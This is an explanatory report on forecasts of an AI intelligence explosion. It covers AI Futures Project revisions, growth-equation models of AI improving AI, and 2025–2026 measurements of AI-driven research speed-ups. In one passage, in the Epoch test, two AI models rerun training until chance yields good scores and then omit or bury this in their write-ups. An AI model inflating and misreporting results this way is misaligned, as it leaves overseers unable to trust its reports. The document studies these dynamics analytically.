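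Even under these definitions, experiments must still run on real chips. The same supporter thought that better judgement and flawless programming might make a given amount of computing power more than 100 times as useful. He based this on how much the best researchers outperform the median, and on the lack of any sign that the gains level off near the top. Nobody has observed a researcher far beyond the human range, so this is an extrapolation. If it is wrong, the limits in the table apply, and waiting for experiments is what slows progress.

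There may also be a limit to how much better the software can get. GATE, a model by the research group Epoch, assumes by default that AI software can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as it was in 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland considered this far too low, and Davidson's model allows a trillion. With the lower limit, progress would soon depend on making more chips, which takes much longer than writing better programs.

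The critic's broader complaint was that each guess in the forecast depends on the one before, so the conclusion is much less certain than any single guess. The clearest example is the last step, which assumes that an AI superb at AI research would need relatively little extra work to become superb at everything else. When another commenter said this assumption needed more argument, one of the forecasters agreed, gave a short defence, and said they had not got around to writing a longer one.

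### What the forecasters changed

Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer in December 2025 that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement. By then, the blogger titotal had criticised the companion model, which forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, and Lifland had promised several changes. Kokotajlo and Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, later admitted two errors in that model. The model did not properly account for software improvements getting harder to find, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would help before the superhuman coder existed. These errors affected when takeoff would start, not how long it would last.

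The group also replaced the takeoff model. In the 2025 version, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the median case of the new version, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before once AI has automated all the research, if nothing improves except its judgement about which experiments to run. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take less than ten months at the old ratio and six and a half years at the new one. The takeoff in the new model is faster than the 1.2 ratio alone implies, because the model also includes growth in computing power, which the old one left out.

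The group's median takeoff became longer as a result, but the group still gave a 38% chance to a takeoff at least as fast as the old median of about a year. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under one year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs and manufactures better chips. The 17-point increase in the three-year estimate shows how much room for judgement remains.

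*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites the group's later estimate that, at full speed, it would take 1.5 years to get from the automated coder to an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This estimate is not directly comparable with the old one-year median because its end point comes before superintelligence. The same forecasters moved their dates earlier again in November 2026, after AI had begun to speed up research at one company. Eleven months before that, Kokotajlo had written that he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on dates, and that arguments over how to model takeoff mattered more, for the time being, than evidence about any of its inputs.

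## Growth equations for AI that improves AI, 2025 and 2026

Many of the takeoff models that economists and forecasters built in 2025 and 2026 start from one equation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. For AI, let A be the quality of the software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let E be the effort that goes into AI research. Apart from a constant,

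dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. Jones assumed λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate a given research team can achieve. Human researchers can therefore keep software improving at a steady rate only if their number keeps growing.

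Once AI supplies all the effort, better software increases the effort too. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, every improvement speeds up the next one, and A reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. The condition for explosive growth is usually written as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns ratio. Solomonoff and Moravec had used the same feedback decades earlier.

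Ord points out that A measures efficiency, so the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. Since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, he treats the result as something of a lower bound on growth.

### A worked example

In September 2026, Alan Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, gave central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate that, with these values, doubling research effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.40, or 2.64, and doubling software quality divides it by 2^1.01, or 2.01. When AI does the research, doubling software quality also doubles research effort, so each doubling of quality raises the growth rate by 31%.

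Suppose that, on the day AI takes over all the research, software is improving fast enough to double every 4.5 months. That is a growth rate of (ln 2)/4.5, or 0.154 a month. The time to the singularity is then

1/((λ − β) × 0.154) = 1/(0.39 × 0.154) = 16.65 months

Most of the growth comes at the very end:

| Months since the start | Software quality | Current doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.5 months |
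| 6 | 3 | 2.9 months |
| 12 | 26 | 5 weeks |
| 15 | 380 | 2 weeks |
| 16 | 4,100 | 5 days |
| 16.5 | 190,000 | 1 day |

Chan and colleagues instead add up separate doublings, each taking 0.76 times as long as the one before. The first nine take about 17 months, by which time software is 512 times as good and progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The infinite series takes 19 months, which is longer than 16.65 months because the pace in this version changes only at the end of each doubling.

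Chan and colleagues treat the singularity date as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction. In the example, the time left until the singularity is always 3.7 times the current doubling time. Four days before it, software would therefore have to double in about a day, which is too little time to train a large model or run most experiments. Physical limits on efficiency must also eventually push r below 1.

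In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar equation to two thousand years of population figures. Its singular date, when the number of people would become infinite, was Friday, 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues noted in October 2026 that the population was still finite. Even if the AI equation fails near its own singular date, the interval would hardly change, because software in the example is already a thousand times as good after 15.5 months. If growth stopped then, the equation would have been off by about five weeks.

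The letter r has two meanings in these papers. Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β, and the other meaning is λ/β. In the example, the exponent is 1.39 and λ/β is 1.386, but they are so close only because β is nearly 1. If λ were 2 and β were 0.5, the exponent would be 2.5 and λ/β would be 4. Both exceed 1 in exactly the same cases, so confusing them affects estimates of speed but not of whether an explosion happens.

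### How well anyone knows the returns ratio

Researchers estimate r from the past. If research effort and software quality have both grown at steady rates, the equation holds only when

r = growth rate of software quality / growth rate of research effort

If software has improved faster than the effort behind it has grown, r is above 1. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, describes this as the usual empirical case for expecting an explosion.

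Software quality and research effort are both hard to measure. If quality triples every year and effort grows by a factor of 2.2, r is ln 3/ln 2.2, or 1.39. If effort instead grows by a factor of 3.5, r is only 0.88. AI companies have increased their computing power much faster than their staff, so an economist who counts mainly people will get a higher r than one who counts mainly chips. Economists can't easily separate the effects of staff and computing power using historical data, because companies increased both at once. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose estimates Chan and colleagues build on, argued in November 2025 that the debate needs experiments.

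One of the estimates that Chan and colleagues cite gives r a 90% chance of lying between 0.73 and 2.09. Keeping β at 1.01 and the initial doubling time at 4.5 months, the range covers everything from no explosion to one within six months:

| r | Time to the singularity |
|---|---|
| 0.73 | Never |
| 1.05 | 10.7 years |
| 1.10 | 5.4 years |
| 1.20 | 2.7 years |
| 1.39 | 1.4 years |
| 2.09 | 6 months |

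An interval of five to ten years requires r to be between about 1.05 and 1.11, and nobody can measure r that precisely. So if the simple equation is right, probably either the interval is too short for a dominance contest under the five-year rule or no explosion happens.

Li and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to the same estimate, as an illustration rather than a forecast. It gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait for an explosion is 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. Overall, the chance of an explosion within five years is 63%, the chance of a later one is 11%, and the chance of none is 26%. The average wait is infinite even if an explosion is certain to come, because it depends almost entirely on values of r just above 1, which produce enormously long waits.

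The central estimate of λ, 1.40, is also strange. It means that doubling the effort makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although Jones assumed that extra researchers get in one another's way. A figure above 1 might make sense if better software makes each AI researcher cleverer as well as cheaper to run, but it needs a justification of that kind. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and there would be no explosion. With λ still at 1 but β low enough to keep r at 1.386, the singularity would come after 23 months instead of 17. The length of the interval therefore depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio, r, so measuring r perfectly would not be enough to determine it.

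Jones's theory has rivals, too. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* raises the concern that forecasters interested in AI have relied on it too much, partly because Jones happens to share their interests. Economists found in 2020 that improving individual products at a steady rate has taken more and more research. But entrepreneurs may respond by switching from a product that has become hard to improve to a new one that is easier to improve. AI companies could similarly switch to a new way of building AI. A β measured within a single approach would then be too high, and the explosion could come sooner than the equation suggests if someone finds the new approach in time.

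### Chip research and the wider economy

AI companies can also get more AI researchers by using better chips or buying more. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends Jones's equation to a network of research sectors, where progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. It also adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

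A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the loops matter together. The size of the AI workforce depends on software efficiency, computing power per dollar, and spending on chips. Suppose that 1% more research effort eventually raises software efficiency by 0.6% and computing power per dollar by 0.3%. The workforce then grows by 0.9%, less than the 1% increase in research effort, so growth slows down. If the larger workforce also produces enough extra output to raise spending on chips by 0.2%, the total is 1.1%, and growth speeds up. Software research alone has an r of only 0.6 in this example, so someone who studied only a software company would wrongly rule out an explosion.

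Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. The low level of automation needed in other sectors is perhaps the most surprising part of the result. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language account of the feedback loops in which AI improves AI, concludes that an intelligence explosion "has become a question of parameters".

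Six years is just above the five-year limit and well below ten. An explosion that depended partly on chip production and economic output would also be easier to see than one inside a software company, because it would require new factories, data centres and power stations. Opponents would have more warning and would have physical targets.

### Shortages of chips and limits on teamwork

The simple equation counts AI researchers but not the experiments they need to run. Suppose research effort depends on both:

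E = (AI researchers)^a × (chips for experiments)^(1 − a)

If the stock of chips is fixed, effort grows only as A^a, and an explosion requires a × λ to exceed β. In the worked example, this means a must be above 0.72. If a is 0.85, the singularity is 36 months away instead of 17. If a is 0.5, so that researchers and chips matter equally, there is no explosion.

One reply is that better software also lets experiments use less computing power. If a test needs half as much as before, the same chips can run twice as many tests, and both inputs grow together again. This works well for small experiments, but less well if the only way to find out whether a method suits the largest models is to train one, since those models may keep getting larger. Another reply, made in "AI 2027", is that AI researchers could choose better experiments and so get more progress out of each chip.

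The formula assumes that extra thinking can always make up for missing experiments to some degree. If it can't, Amdahl's law applies, and the slowest task limits the overall speed of research. Davidson and colleagues find that these bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. For example, if the share of work that people still do halves every year, the limit on the research speed-up doubles every year. The dispute is then about how long the last tasks will remain unautomated, which cannot be inferred from historical growth rates.

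Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch, thinks the equation has a different gap. It implies that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. His counterexample is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

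AI research also has steps that must happen in order. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only faster chips or other new technology can shorten an experiment in which each calculation depends on the previous one. A million AI researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. These constraints limit how much effort a company can use at any given time. Trammell calls the tools that raise this limit parallelization technology, and gives teams of AI agents as an example.

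The outcome depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the growth of research effort, the standard result holds. If it rises somewhat more slowly, the explosion still happens, but later. If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation makes progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. In the worked example, if the ceiling limits research from the start, it must rise by more than 65% with every doubling of software quality for a singularity to occur.

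Trammell still considers an explosion probable. Switching from human to AI researchers could immediately raise the ceiling a long way, because new copies start with the same knowledge and don't need years of education. AI researchers also presumably won't leave to found rival companies. Copies of one model currently share the same biases, so a hundred of them may be worth little more than one, but he expects developers to be able to make them more varied than any human team. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time to see when extra agents stop helping. This would separate the limits on teamwork from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, two effects that are mixed together in past data.

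### Ord's theorem on generation time

All these equations assume that each improvement contributes to research immediately. In practice, an AI company has to design, train and test a system before that system can help build the next one. Ord models this as separate rounds, each with its own generation time.

Suppose every round increases capability by the square of its current value. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. At six months per round, this takes two and a half years. The growth is far faster than exponential, but capability is finite on every date because only a limited number of rounds have happened by then and each adds a finite amount. From the same start, the smooth equation dA/dt = A², with time in units of six months, reaches infinity after six months.

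Ord's singularity theorem gives the exact requirement. Let Tₙ be the duration of round n, and let ΔAₙ be the capability that round n adds. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions both hold:

- **The Zeno condition:** T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite sum, so infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.
- **The boundlessness condition:** ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

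The Zeno condition fails if the generation time is fixed or never falls below some positive minimum, even if growth is faster in each round. If infinitely many rounds fit into a year, the improvements don't need to get larger. Adding 1 in each round is enough for unlimited growth within that year.

Two of Ord's examples show that whether the theorem predicts a singularity depends little on speed in the ordinary sense. In the first, round n takes 1/n months and multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level. Starting from 1, capability becomes a number with 620 digits after four rounds, or just over two months. There is never a singularity, because the total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … months, grows without limit. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to capability. This leads to a singularity, but only after more than eight years, and halfway there capability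 is about 70 times its starting level. People who wanted to resist the machines would have much more time in the second case, even though it ends in a singularity.

Growth can therefore be explosive in every practical sense without a singularity. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, and the pattern continued, it would be about 80 million times its starting value after two years but still finite on every date. Ord concludes that faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity is the default once generation time is included, whereas the smooth equations had suggested that such growth almost always leads to a singularity.

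Generation times vary greatly with the kind of improvement. An AI system can rewrite its own software tools in seconds, but better methods for training a new model take months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Ord thinks the faster kinds of improvement would soon stop producing gains unless the slower ones advanced too. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered AI systems that speed up the training of their own successors, so that each generation arrives sooner. Neither they nor Ord suggested that this could continue forever.

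On the path Ord considers likely, therefore, progress begins at its human pace, then accelerates as automation shortens each round. Once the rounds can get no shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off as capability approaches some ceiling. He warns that this could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and nothing else changed, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

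He also warns that some measures can reach infinity harmlessly. For example, engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures, so a system that never failed at one kind of task would have an infinite score even if it were useless at everything else. The evaluation group METR's time horizon, a widely used measure based on how long a task AI can complete, behaves similarly.

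Li and colleagues prove a related result for a version of Jones's equation in which new software takes a fixed time to reach the AI workforce. A delay of any length prevents a singularity, whatever the value of r. This is because research effort depends on how good the software was one delay earlier. All the effort during each delay period comes from software that existed when the period began, so progress in that period must be finite.

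A delay changes the length of the interval less dramatically. In the worked example, a three-month delay would remove the singularity but only roughly double the time people have before a thousandfold improvement, from 15.5 months to about 33. Growth would still be much faster than exponential, with the logarithm of software quality eventually doubling every 6.4 months.

### Why the date stays uncertain

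Discoveries don't arrive on a schedule. Li and colleagues replace smooth growth with separate improvements that arrive at random, more often as software gets better. Within their model, an explosion is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, just as before, but the single date turns into a range of dates. The width of the range depends on how large the improvements are. These are their figures for the worked example, with r known exactly:

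| Size of each improvement | Average wait | Range with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months |

The date of an intelligence explosion is quite predictable if progress comes from thousands of small refinements. If progress depends on a few breakthroughs, one explosion could take less than seven months and another nearly five years, even with the same equation.

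If each improvement doubles software quality, the standard deviation of the forecast is always 37% of the expected remaining time, so waiting does not reduce the relative uncertainty. The standard deviation is 3.7 months when ten months are left on average, and 3.7 days when ten days are left. This uncertainty is about when the next discoveries will come, so it remains even if researchers know the true values of λ and β.

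If governments need twelve months to put a treaty or an emergency plan in place, and want to be 95% sure of finishing before the explosion, they would have to start while the expected doubling time was still at least 5.6 months. The worked example begins on the day AI takes over all the research, with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so governments that started then would be less than 95% sure of finishing in time.

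They also might not know that an explosion had begun. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement, knows the initial pace, and has to tell steady growth from one particular rate of acceleration with at most a 5% chance of error. If each improvement is a doubling, the observer needs to see nine, which takes 17.3 months on average and leaves 1.7 months. If each improvement is 1%, the observer needs 130, which takes only 6.6 months and leaves about ten. Real observers know much less, because they see product releases and published papers rather than every useful idea. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can prove that growth will or won't reach a singularity, since the answer depends on what happens later. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

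AI companies could also lengthen the interval on purpose. In the equation, moving a fixed share of the AI researchers from improving AI to safety work delays the singularity without preventing it. With λ at 1.40, moving half of them from the start delays it from 17 months to 44. A share that kept rising, from 47% when software was ten times as good to 85% when it was a thousand times as good, would hold growth to an ordinary exponential. Li and colleagues show that safety research could fall behind even then, if it responds less well to extra effort. A company that moved half its AI researchers would also give any rival that did not do the same an advantage of more than two years.

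## What AI systems doing AI research have shown, 2025 and 2026

The growth equations start when AI takes over all AI research. No company was known to have reached that point by December 2026, but several had handed much of the work to AI, so the feedback loop could be measured as well as modelled. The measurements disagree, partly because they measure different things.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It already uses AI agents, which are systems that work through a task by themselves, for example by writing code, running it and fixing the errors. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort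 in mid-August for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'.

This figure counts running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that it equals 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human workday, including parallel agents and agents that other agents start. A researcher who runs four agents on one problem for a little over six hours reaches 3.1 agent-workdays, even if three of the four produce nothing useful.

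Counting code has a similar problem. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. A project that took ten days now takes five and a half, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would go only twice as fast. If each project needed as much code as before, code output would also at most double. A company that writes eight times as much code has therefore either sped up the other half of the work or started writing code that is worth less. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, has tried in a post to infer Anthropic's research speed-up from its code output, and others at METR disagree with the result. One possibility raised in the discussion of the post is that programmers test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

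OpenAI warned against reading its figures as a measure of progress. Researchers ran more experiments per person on average in August 2026 than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had far more computing power. As agents take over the easy tasks, people spend more time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, which then limit the pace of progress. Agents also still needed steering. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

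Some of the other evidence is stronger. The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. Researchers also posted fewer requests for technical help, and fewer came to the office hours where several teams helped people troubleshoot experiments. One of those teams stopped holding office hours so it could work on other improvements. The agents were evidently doing work that people had needed done, but we can't tell from this how much sooner the next model will arrive.

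### Tests of whether AI can do research alone

The research group Epoch tested whether AI could invent a training technique that people had recently invented (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen the paper on it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and keep trying until they succeeded or gave up.

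On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time, it achieved only 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good one. This can make a worthless method look useful. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true value. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them. People would therefore have to check everything such a researcher produced, which would use up some of the time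 it saves.

Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper did better, but still fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique from memory, while Fable 5.1 stopped trying to rebuild it after several bad results. So the models had trouble both finding a new idea and carrying out a known one.

The test is hard because Epoch chose a human idea that had already succeeded. Most human researchers given the same GPU time would probably not have invented anything as good. The test also covers only one technique. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

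In July 2026, CRUX, a Princeton evaluation project, gave agents two research questions from unpublished work, so that the agents could not look up the answers, and asked the original authors to judge the resulting papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both papers. A second model with different supporting software failed in the same ways. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that members of the project recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes it harder to explain the results away. Two questions are a very small sample, though, and authors who have already answered a question may be reluctant to accept a different answer.

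Other tests gave similar results. The company Prime Intellect found large differences between models in how they chose experiments, ran them and interpreted noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that in November 2026 five models fell below the target on a benchmark of 25 research challenges. The models had 12 hours and powerful chips, and had to design their own experiments and measures of success. AI did better on the ordinary work of a research organisation. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored models on tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, including graphic design and planning research projects, and the two best models averaged 65%. AI had failed every task in an earlier attempt that used one employee's tasks.

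Anthropic got a much more impressive result in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

Measurement probably explains much of the difference. Each of the ten failures had a score, so an agent could try something, see whether the score improved, and try again. CRUX's agents had to produce work that an expert would find convincing, which they could not check as easily. But Epoch's task also had a clear score, and agents failed at it, so a clear score is not enough. The number of easy improvements left to find may also matter. Leading companies have been improving training methods for years, while far fewer people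 have worked on reducing sycophancy in small models.

These tests don't rule out that AI is speeding up research, since an agent that never has an original idea can still help a person test ideas sooner. But if people keep supplying the ideas, the time they need to do so limits how fast research can go, as Amdahl's law implies.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure the speed-up at a company. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving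 its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the drop. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

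*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check these conclusions properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That reason is plausible, but the public can see only a benchmark trend and has to trust METR that the rest of the evidence supports it. The redactions also cover METR's reasons for the attribution to AI, which is the part that matters most for the feedback loop.

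*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version was more reassuring. It said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

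The acceleration is also hard to see from outside the AI companies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise the same pace as before. The steeper trend appears once the company's unreleased models are included. If that remains true, outsiders will learn of a takeoff some months after it starts, which would leave them little time to respond if it lasts only a year or two.

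### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling researchers' speed

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers far more than a doubling suggests. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Growth in AI capability comes from both computing power and software. If AI speeds up only software, software has to improve more than twice as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. Suppose the old growth rate was 1, with half of it from software. To reach a rate of 2 while computing power still contributes 0.5, software has to contribute 1.5, three times its old rate. If software used to supply two-thirds of the growth, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

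Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on chips for experiments. If both matter equally, the rate of progress rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it for several months takes still more labour. Cotra estimates that roughly ten times as much is needed, and compares this to putting researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. A team ten times larger would get much less done than the team in the bubble, because more people have to coordinate.

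Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, which may support the estimate. However, in May METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that labour and chips matter equally. If labour's exponent were 0.7 instead of 0.5, a threefold gain in software progress would take a fivefold increase in labour instead of a ninefold one.

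The same arithmetic supports a sceptical reading. If nine times the labour makes software improve three times as fast, then 81 times the labour makes it improve nine times as fast. If software originally supplied half the growth, overall progress is then five times its old rate. With a fixed supply of chips, AI must therefore help researchers far more to produce each further gain. Cotra thinks it may well do so, because each improvement in AI also makes researchers faster, and reckons that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The returns ratio was meant to show whether these gains outpace the diminishing returns, but one year of accelerated progress is too short to settle the question.

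### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

METR's report was the biggest reason the AI Futures Project changed its mind in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues took 80% of a doubling to mean that AI had sped up progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate, five months earlier than in the "AI 2027" scenario. In August, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their own model.

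In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had felt more confident than usual. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported only slightly earlier dates, along with better methods and evidence. In their favourite new method, they subtracted 1 from the speed-up that AI gives software engineers and assumed that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. An engineer who works 1.5 times as fast with AI would then work 2, 3 and 5 times as fast after successive equal periods. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

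For the November update, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher, which could replace a company's human researchers.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
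| Extend the growing benefit from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software alone can produce an explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the older model's simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates are less independent than they look, since most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic and several depend on METR's estimate. For the forecast in the last row, Lifland and colleagues ran their existing model with many different inputs and discarded the runs that did not fit the new evidence. Very few runs had predicted a speed-up of 1.7, so the forecast depends on a handful of unusual ones. Because the model so rarely predicted this speed-up, its structure may be wrong as well as its inputs. When they also required the runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast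 dates moved later. They investigated why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both happen, the second will follow the first by less than a year. AI had perhaps sped up progress by a fifth by May 2026, and the interval from then until AI beats top experts would be about 20 months. That is far shorter than the five years a contest for dominance supposedly needs, but the forecasters give this timeline only about even odds.

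How quickly the speed-up grows from here is mostly a guess. Suppose it was 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, and that a superhuman AI researcher corresponds to a speed-up of 25, as the 2025 takeoff forecast assumed. The two measurements fit all three of these patterns:

| Pattern | Speed-up in May 2027 | Time from November 2026 to a speed-up of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| It rises by 0.5 every six months | 2.2 | 23 years |
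| It grows by 42% every six months | 2.4 | 3.9 years |
| The part above 1 grows 3.5-fold every six months | 3.5 | 17 months |

A measurement in May 2027 could rule out some of these patterns if it were more precise than METR's. A confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around a central figure of 1.9 would be too wide to distinguish the slowest pattern from the middle one, even though they differ by 19 years in how much time they leave people.

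### Why other forecasters expect later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates, collected in April and May 2026 from experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments). Assuming that AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at some point this century, the median expert expected this to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

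Different definitions cannot explain most of the roughly twenty-year gap. The AI Futures Project sets a higher standard of skill, since its AI must beat the very best experts rather than the 90th percentile, but the institute's requirement of every occupation is somewhat broader than "virtually all tasks". The panel also answered half a year before METR's report, so it could not consider it. The rest of the gap probably comes from disagreement about whether faster AI research soon leads to AI that can do everything else. The AI Futures Project assumes that an AI superb at research quickly becomes superb at other work. Someone who expects each profession to need its own data, testing and experience can accept all of METR's figures and still forecast 2050.

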